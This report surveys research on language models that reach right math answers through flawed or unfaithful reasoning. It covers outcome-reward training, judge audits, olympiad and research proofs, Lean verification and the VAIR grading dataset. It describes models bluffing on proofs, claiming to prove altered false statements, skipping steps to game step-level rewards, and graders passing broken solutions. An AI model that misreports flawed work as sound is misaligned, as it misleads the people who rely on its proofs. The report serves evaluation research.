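The second solution gets a product that is 6 too low and leaves out the 6 pencils Nora keeps, so the errors cancel. If Nora kept 11 pencils, the right answer would be 5, but this solution would still give 6. On the original problem, a program that compares final answers with an answer key gives both solutions full marks.

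### Answers or steps

Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, and process supervision rewards correct individual steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers, and trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in two ways:

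- For outcome supervision, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept every solution with the right final answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle.
- For process supervision, the model learned to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had written for GSM8K.

At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and its most common answer was used as its final answer. The two models had similar error rates, with 23.5% of final answers wrong under outcome supervision and 22.3% under process supervision. People then checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. In the earlier formulas, this makes A − P about 15 points for the first model and 9 for the second. These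 step figures are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9% counting only errors that both raters flagged, or 31.7% counting errors that either rater flagged.

In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but explained the second step with the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day". Training did not discourage this error because the final answer, 12, was still correct.

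Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model learns from people's judgments of the steps. Either can pick the best of the 96 solutions, and the outcome reward model can also replace the answer check during training.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed steps among right answers (%) |
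|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Surprisingly, the model in the last row made far fewer reasoning errors than the model trained directly on right answers, even though, apart from the five worked examples, its training used only whether final answers were right. The outcome reward model seems to have learned to recognise good steps, since its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Most solutions that begin "3 × 12 = 30" end in a wrong answer, so a model that has seen many of them can learn to mark that step down even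 in the rare solution where a second error makes the final answer right, which a plain answer check can't do. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on the subject, because in school mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

### Harder problems leave more room for luck

Solutions with correct final answers are more likely to contain flawed steps when the problems are harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first error, if any, in solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had a flawed step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (mostly competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set.

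Longer solutions explain little of this. The average solution grew from about five steps to about eight, which at GSM8K's error rate per step would raise the flawed share to only 5% or 6%. The standard is also harder to meet on hard problems, because a missing justification counts as an error and olympiad problems need more justification. The researchers threw out about 30% of the solutions because the annotators disagreed, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

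Part of the rise would happen even if unsound solutions were no more likely to reach the right answer. Suppose that sound solutions always end in the right answer and 10% of unsound ones do. About 1% of the right answers then have bad reasoning behind them on problems where 90% of solutions are sound, compared with 47% on problems where only 10% are sound. The share rises because fewer of the solutions are sound.

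### Where a flawed solution enters the training

Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A common version, the GRPO algorithm, works like this:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
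3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. Training makes the words of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to Nora's problem. Three are sound, one has the cancelling errors, and four end in a wrong answer. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the four solutions with right answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training therefore makes the false step "3 × 12 = 30" more likely, because it appears in a solution with the right answer. If one of the wrong solutions was sound until an error in the final division, training makes its correct steps less likely too.

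Now suppose all eight solutions reach the answer 6, but two of them contain errors that cancel out. Every reward equals the average, so the problem provides no training signal. Once a model reliably reaches the right answer to a problem, answer checking can't correct any bad reasoning that remains.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, estimated that in three models, 20% to 40% of solutions with right answers contained flawed reasoning. When they then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at around 30%. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the reasoning, so these figures are rougher than the ones from human annotators.

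### Does rewarding answers improve the reasoning?

*Right Is Not Enough* represents the pessimistic side of a debate that ran through 2025. Its graders found sound reasoning behind only about half of the right answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards for correct final answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, but the graders judged none of those 13 solutions sound. On the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 52 of 59 answers were right, and 28 of those had sound reasoning. Of the flawed solutions, 59.8% contained logical fallacies and 34.1% relied on guessing, for instance by spotting a pattern in a few cases without proving it.

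*Right Is Not Enough* attributes this to answer-only rewards, but it doesn't compare the models with their versions before that training, which might have reasoned even worse. The paper also reports that flawed solutions are entering the data used to train later models, and that they make up 57.7% of a sample from one such dataset, OpenMathReasoning. Its results table gives the same number for the opposite quantity, the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning on OpenMathReasoning problems, so I would not rely on the figure.

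Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer rewards improve reasoning as well. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. In a large group, the average advantages are:

Sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

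Unsound solutions: −p(α − β)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training favours sound reasoning without checking it. For example, with p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41 and the advantages are about +1.0 and −0.4.

The result concerns unsound solutions as a whole, but training can still make a particular kind more common. In the same example, a shortcut that gives the right answer 60% of the time earns more than the average reward of 0.41, so training reinforces it until the model's overall accuracy on the problem passes 60%. Guessing a formula from small cases may well be a shortcut of this kind. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

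### CoT-Pass@K

They ran these experiments in reply to Yue and colleagues, who had compared models before and after RLVR by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

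Wen and colleagues objected that an untrained model with hundreds of attempts will hit some right answers through bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K solutions has both the right answer and correct reasoning. To estimate the two measures, a tester draws G solutions to a problem and counts the C with the right answer and the D with the right answer and correct reasoning:

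Pass@K = 1 − binom(G − C, K) / binom(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − binom(G − D, K) / binom(G, K)

Here binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The final score is the average over all problems. If 4 of 10 solutions have the right answer and only one of those 4 is sound, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%. With K = 1, Pass@K is answer accuracy and CoT-Pass@K is proof accuracy.

Wen and colleagues used two years of problems from the AIME, an American math competition, to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The base model again caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, and absent on a set with many physics questions.

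They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. It rose from the start, unlike in Ding and colleagues' run, which used a smaller model and a different judge. But it rose slowly, and after 180 training steps a substantial fraction of the solutions to the easier training problems still had flawed reasoning, even though nearly all the answers were right. So even on the optimistic account, rewarding right answers improves the reasoning but doesn't fix all of it.

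*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reached a more limited conclusion on GSM8K. It found that RLVR made the steps fit together better, especially on problems the model got right only after this training, but it warns against treating this coherence as proof that the solutions are valid.

### An audit of the judge

Wen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to check by hand, so they used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts themselves. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested that judge and two larger ones. They damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and counted how often each judge still approved them. The table gives the approval rates in per cent.

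| Solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less strongly when the same wrong number also ran through the reasoning, even though that makes the solution worse. They were mostly checking whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

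This doesn't directly undermine Wen and colleagues' result. A lenient judge would approve some of the untrained model's flawed solutions, and over 1,024 attempts even occasional mistakes like this would push its CoT-Pass@K up towards its Pass@K. Leniency should therefore have hidden the trained model's advantage. The judge must have rejected some of the untrained model's solutions, but the audit makes it doubtful that invalid reasoning was always the reason. It could have rejected some for missing steps or an untidy layout. The audit is also limited, because the researchers didn't check by hand whether each changed number mattered to later steps.

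The measure also adds less information for newer models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for newer small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Either the newer models reason better or they write in a way that judges are more likely to accept, and we can't tell which because the judge misses planted errors.

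### Does the answer use the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked what RLVR does to faithfulness, which neither Pass@K nor CoT-Pass@K measures. They used two tests:

- Causal importance: cut the reasoning off at each point, make the model answer at once, and measure how far the probability of its final answer differs from what it was with the full reasoning. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason.
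- Sufficiency: delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the other model gives the same answer both times.

Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle generally improved its accuracy, but the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. On a matrix-editing task, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On geometry, where it wrote out equations and intersections, both causal importance and sufficiency rose.

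The likely reason is that the model didn't need written reasoning for many of these puzzles. Where both scores ended low, training it to answer directly worked about as well. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't train a model to use its written steps when it can do without them, and those steps are then a post hoc rationalization at best. This is probably less of a problem in harder mathematics, where the model can't get the answer without working it out.

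Yu and colleagues found two ways to fix the problem. On eight of the worst tasks, they first trained the model on 64 explanations per task, which came from a stronger model and left out the answers. After RLVR, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either score to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

### Paying for the steps

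Ding and colleagues trained a small model to detect flawed reasoning and changed the rewards to 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. A flawed solution with the right answer then scores above the group average when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below it when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. Training therefore encourages these flawed solutions early on, when the model can rarely do better, and discourages them later.

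This timing matters because flawed solutions help at first. When Ding and colleagues treated them as failures from the beginning, the model improved more slowly early on but ended up better. With the graduated reward, the share of flawed solutions fell and scores rose on mathematics and general science questions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar result for rewards based on a marking scheme for each problem, which cut unexplained jumps to the right answer by 71%.

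Rewards for steps can go wrong as well. Ding and colleagues rewarded the model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, which produced more of the unexplained jumps that the reward was meant to prevent. Grading the complete proof, as developers have done for olympiad problems, also penalizes skipped steps.

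## Olympiad and research mathematics: from correct answers to accepted proofs

Olympiad contestants must write proofs, and an answer alone earns few or no marks. In early 2025, language models matched top contestants in competitions that ask only for a number, but scored close to zero on problems that required proofs. A year later the best models wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, and by October 2026 they could solve most of the unpublished research problems that mathematicians set for them.

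### Turning a proof into a question with an answer

"Prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b" has no final answer for a program to compare. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, got around this by rewriting such problems in two ways:

- A bound problem asks for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. The answer is 2.
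- A relation problem asks which sign (such as ≥, = or <) belongs between a + b and 2√(ab). The answer is ≥.

Their test set, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level problems by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A language model acting as the final-answer judge picks out the answer and checks that it equals the correct one, even in a different form, such as 1/√2 for √2/2. Four more judges each look for one kind of flaw in the steps:

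- a general conclusion drawn from a few tested values
- a missing or unjustified step
- a rounded number, such as 1.414 for √2, where the argument needs the exact value
- an arithmetic mistake, which the judge finds by running the calculation as code

A solution counts towards overall accuracy only if it passes all five judges.

The bound problem above shows why the first flaw is so tempting. A model can compute (a + b)/√(ab) for a few pairs of numbers, getting 2 for a = b = 1, 2.5 for 1 and 4, and about 3.3 for 1 and 9. The smallest value is 2, so it correctly answers C = 2. But the test at a = b = 1 shows only that C can't be larger than 2. The tests don't rule out a smaller ratio for some other pair. A proof has to cover every pair. Since (√a − √b)² is never negative, expanding it gives a + b − 2√(ab) ≥ 0 for all of them.

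The same method fails on a² + 2b² ≥ C·ab, which looks almost identical. The ratio of a² + 2b² to ab is 3 for a = b = 1, 3 for a = 2 and b = 1, and 4.5 for a = 1 and b = 2, which suggests C = 3. But at a = 3 and b = 2, the left side is 17 and 3ab is 18. The right constant is 2√2, or about 2.83. Olympiad inequalities often have their extreme case where the variables are equal, so testing simple values works often enough to produce a good answer score.

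The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 9.5 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 |
| Grok 3 | 54.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.0 |

About one in twelve of Grok 3 mini's right answers came with a solution that passed, compared with more than half of o3's. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably had low answer scores because solutions were limited to 10,000 tokens. With a higher limit, o3's overall accuracy rose to about 31%, while o1's stayed at 8%.

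On average, 85% of a model's solutions had a logical gap and 60% relied on generalising from tested values, but only 7% contained a miscalculation. The overall scores may be somewhat too low, because one mistaken objection from any judge is enough to fail a solution. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions and found 91% agreement on average.

### People grade the proofs

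Human graders found much the same thing that spring. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release, too soon for the solutions to have entered training data. The team tested some other models later. Each model tried every problem four times. Former olympiad contestants, two per problem, marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42.

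The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 did best, with 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Models almost always claimed success, but the graders saw many unjustified leaps, including crucial steps that a model called "trivial", and patterns from small cases presented as general results.

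QwQ made the opposite mistake on problem 5. It correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

These results don't measure the gap directly, because the models' high answer scores came from other, easier competitions. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared answer and proof accuracy on the same 112 competition problems, all with known final answers. People checked the proofs in solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its answer accuracy when a correct proof was also required. OpenAI's o3 had similar answer accuracy but lost almost 30% of it, and only 59.5% of its answers contained a correct proof.

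By mid-2025 the gap depended heavily on the model, and readers couldn't tell from an answer score which models had a large one. The human labels are fairly reliable. Two people grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 5% per grader. The full corpus has 5,062 proofs, of which more than 1,700 are incorrect. The model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of the incorrect proofs, and all but five of those admissions came from o3.

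### Rewarding the proof

Rewarding final answers can't teach a model to prove theorems, because a theorem has no separate answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one model to grade proofs and then rewarded another for proofs that the grader accepted.

Experts first gave sample proofs a score s of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The grader, called a verifier, had to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. Its reward for predicting s′ was 1 − |s′ − s|.

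Under this reward, a verifier could give a bad proof the right score but justify it with an error that wasn't there, so the gap between answers and reasoning reappeared in the verifier. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors in a critique are real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

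The proof-writing model also has to grade itself. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

and the self-assessment score depends on how close the model's own grade is to the verifier's and on whether the errors it reports are real. If the critique is otherwise perfect, the reward works out like this:

| Proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
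| Sound (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed (0) | 1 | 0 |

Answer-only rewards did not penalize the models of early 2025 for bluffing, but bluffing now reduces the reward. The model does best by finding and fixing its own errors before it submits.

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revises the best proofs until one passes all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs, which matters because a flawed proof could in principle pass by exploiting weaknesses in the verifier. They judged that the system had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90.

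### Olympiads in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI reached the same level on that year's IMO, scoring 35 of 42 points. In December, the Putnam organisers graded new proofs by a DeepSeek model that used the DeepSeekMath-V2 search procedure. The model scored 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena testing platform.

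The platform also tested models on the 2026 USAMO. A panel of language models graded the solutions first, and people reviewed every one. The next table compares those scores with scores on final-answer competition problems and on BrokenArXiv, all in per cent. In BrokenArXiv, models are asked to prove results from recent research papers that have been altered to make them false, and a model passes if it declines to do so.

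| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | Declined to "prove" a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

The two OpenAI models no longer show the deficit in proof writing that Petrov and colleagues found a year earlier. It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from training on graded proofs, because the models also changed in many other ways. The first two columns cover different problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between answer and proof accuracy. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are four points apart on answers and 48 points apart on the olympiad, so answer scores remain a poor guide to proofs.

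The last column is more worrying. GPT-5.4 wrote almost perfect olympiad proofs, but when given a false research statement, it claimed to have proved it 62% of the time. No valid derivation of a false statement exists, so all of those proofs must contain an error. Olympiads don't test this, because organisers don't ask contestants to prove false statements.

### Research problems

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research with unpublished solutions. A pilot in February 2026 had few controls. OpenAI, for instance, sometimes had people choose the best of several attempts to submit, and conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like".

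The second batch, in June, was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten problems, with no human help, and about 30 experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, the same standard journals apply to human papers. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) counts six or seven problems solved by the best system and four or five by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, depending on how borderline cases are treated.

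The referees repeatedly found that the systems worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Such a proof can be correct in almost every line and still fail to establish the theorem.

First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on 14 October. The scoring deducted points for wrong solutions, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than to submit a wrong solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. It combines several models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven on its own. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights are public, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors. Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered, according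 to the scores on First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) page.

These most recent figures measure only proof accuracy, because a problem worded as "prove this" reveals that the statement is true. Checking whether a proof is correct still takes a lot of work. Thirty specialists needed two days in one room to check this batch, and Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the previous batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

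### A program that checks every step

A proof assistant takes over the checking of proofs. The idea rests on a definition by the mathematician David Hilbert, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recalls. Under this definition, a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A then B". A program can check mechanically whether a text meets this definition. Lean, the proof assistant that most AI projects use, has a richer logic, but a small program called the kernel still accepts or rejects each step.

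The puzzle about Charlie from the beginning of this report looks like this in Lean:

```
example (blue kind young big quiet : Prop)
    (fact5  : big)
    (fact16 : blue)
    (rule10 : young ∧ ¬kind → big)
    (rule11 : blue → kind)
    (rule12 : kind → young)
    (rule18 : big ∧ young → quiet) : quiet :=
  rule18 ⟨fact5, rule12 (rule11 fact16)⟩
```

Everything before ":=" states the theorem, and the last line is the proof. From the inside out, the proof applies rule 11 to "Charlie is blue", rule 12 to the result, and rule 18 to "big" and "young" together. The invalid derivation would replace the last line with "rule18 ⟨fact5, rule10 fact5⟩". Lean rejects this even though Charlie is young, because rule 10 requires a proof of "young and not kind", and fact5 proves only "big". Lean is stricter here than the automated prover of Zheng and colleagues, which would have accepted this step, but Lean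 accepts any valid derivation and needs no reference proof.

A system that gets credit only for proofs that Lean accepts can't score higher on verdicts than on derivations, but everything has to be spelled out. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of 41 recent research results in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a system that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. A simpler version, which just alternates between writing Lean and checking it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

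### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of the primes. It holds that every number where the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2.

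The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. No team of referees could read that, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
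3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers wrote a file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other people, in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Several checkers are better than one because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean had a soundness bug that could have let it accept a false theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files of the proof. They rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simplest way to cheat, assuming the hard part as an axiom. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

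### Does the formal statement match the claim?

After the checks above, a person only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long, and Mathlib's contributors wrote it well before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit the proof.

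A new statement deserves more suspicion. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading one. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used a subtraction of this kind where the conjecture needs an exact equality. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true, even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

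Mismatches also occur when nobody intends to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that in many cases nobody had yet systematically done the necessary tests. In a passage reposted by theHigherGeometer (2026), he counts about 38 of 290 theorems whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI "never claimed" otherwise and had offered the files only as code accompanying the papers.

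Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise a different objection, about the proof rather than the statement. OpenAI had announced a proof, in both mathematical prose and Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the prose one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty argument.

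If they are right, a written proof could contain an invalid step even though the accompanying Lean file establishes the same conclusion by another route. Lean would then have verified the conclusion but not the written derivation. A mismatch doesn't show that the written proof is wrong, only that Lean hasn't checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This limits automation in general, but a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its Lean version. Alpöge's proof is less exposed to the objection because Alpöge released it as Lean code, so the kernel checked the proof itself.

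### How the model found it

Lean checks the finished derivation. The proof file doesn't record the dead ends, numerical experiments or lucky guesses that came before it, so two models that searched in different ways could submit the same proof. A proof can also pass the check without anyone understanding it. Two days after the release of the Riemann proof, KIberblick reported that nobody understood it yet.

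Understanding a result takes separate work from formally verifying it. When Claude produced an earlier result about the zeta function, Anthropic had two mathematicians study what was new in it and how it related to previous research. At the same time, another staff member worked with Claude on the Lean version.

The text of a proof sometimes shows where its argument came from. In First Proof's second batch, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof of a similar problem that the geometry problem's author had published earlier. Several of the solutions copied that paper's terminology and even its labels without citing it, so the referees could identify the source. A Lean version with the labels changed would have been just as valid, but the referees could not have identified the source from it.

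Developers could publish more about the search. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the hundreds of results in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts and a record of the model's attempts. OpenAI calls these records "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues object that they are only compressed summaries.

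## VAIR: asking models to grade solutions with a right answer and a broken argument

Lean can check only proofs written in Lean. Language models give most of their reasoning in ordinary prose, so measuring its proof accuracy requires a judge to read it. People are too slow to do this at scale. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on ten research problems in number theory that drew 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge, as Sheng and colleagues did for IneqMath.

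A model grading a solution can work out the answer itself, find that answer at the end of the solution, and pass the solution without following the argument. It then misses invalid reasoning just as a check against an answer key would. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") to find out how often this happens.

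### Four ways to break a solution

In one of their problems, Jeff has 60 matchbox vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. There are two cars for every truck, so trucks make up a third of the collection, and Jeff has 60 ÷ 3 = 20 trucks.

Sun and colleagues broke solutions in four ways while keeping the answer. On Jeff's problem, the results might look like this:

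- Missing premise: the question no longer gives the total of 60, but the solution still uses it.
- Shuffled reasoning: "So 60 ÷ 3 = 20 trucks. That makes three shares. Trucks are one share and cars are two."
- Missing reasoning: "Trucks are one share and cars are two, so there are 20 trucks."
- Circular reasoning: "There are 20 trucks because 20 is the number of trucks that the collection must contain."

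The dataset has 1,001 broken solutions, 228 to 259 of each kind. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions, and the researchers checked the whole set by hand.

Two control sets have 861 solutions each. One contains the original sound solutions, and the other contains solutions with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for solutions without any flaw. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less.

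### The matchbox cars

In the published circular solution to Jeff's problem, invented principles, such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", obscure the lack of an argument. The solution states, without any calculation, that the number of trucks must be 20 because 20 is the only number that, when doubled to give the number of cars, completes the set of 60.

GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. The model credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, solved that equation itself, and checked that 20 + 40 = 60. It dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary terminology that didn't justify taking off marks.

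This verdict is less absurd than Sun and colleagues make it sound. The solution states the right condition, and 20 meets it, which is a good part of what such a small problem requires. But the solution only asserts that no other number would work, and a grader told to reserve full marks for flawless reasoning should have deducted something.

### Nine models and 195 people

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. On the control sets, they graded sound solutions correctly at least 90.5% of the time and solutions with wrong answers at least 97.4% of the time. On the broken solutions with right answers, OpenAI's o1 graded correctly only 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

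Sun and colleagues gave similar tasks to 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the broken solutions, a gap of only about six points. The adults spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading a broken solution than when solving a problem.

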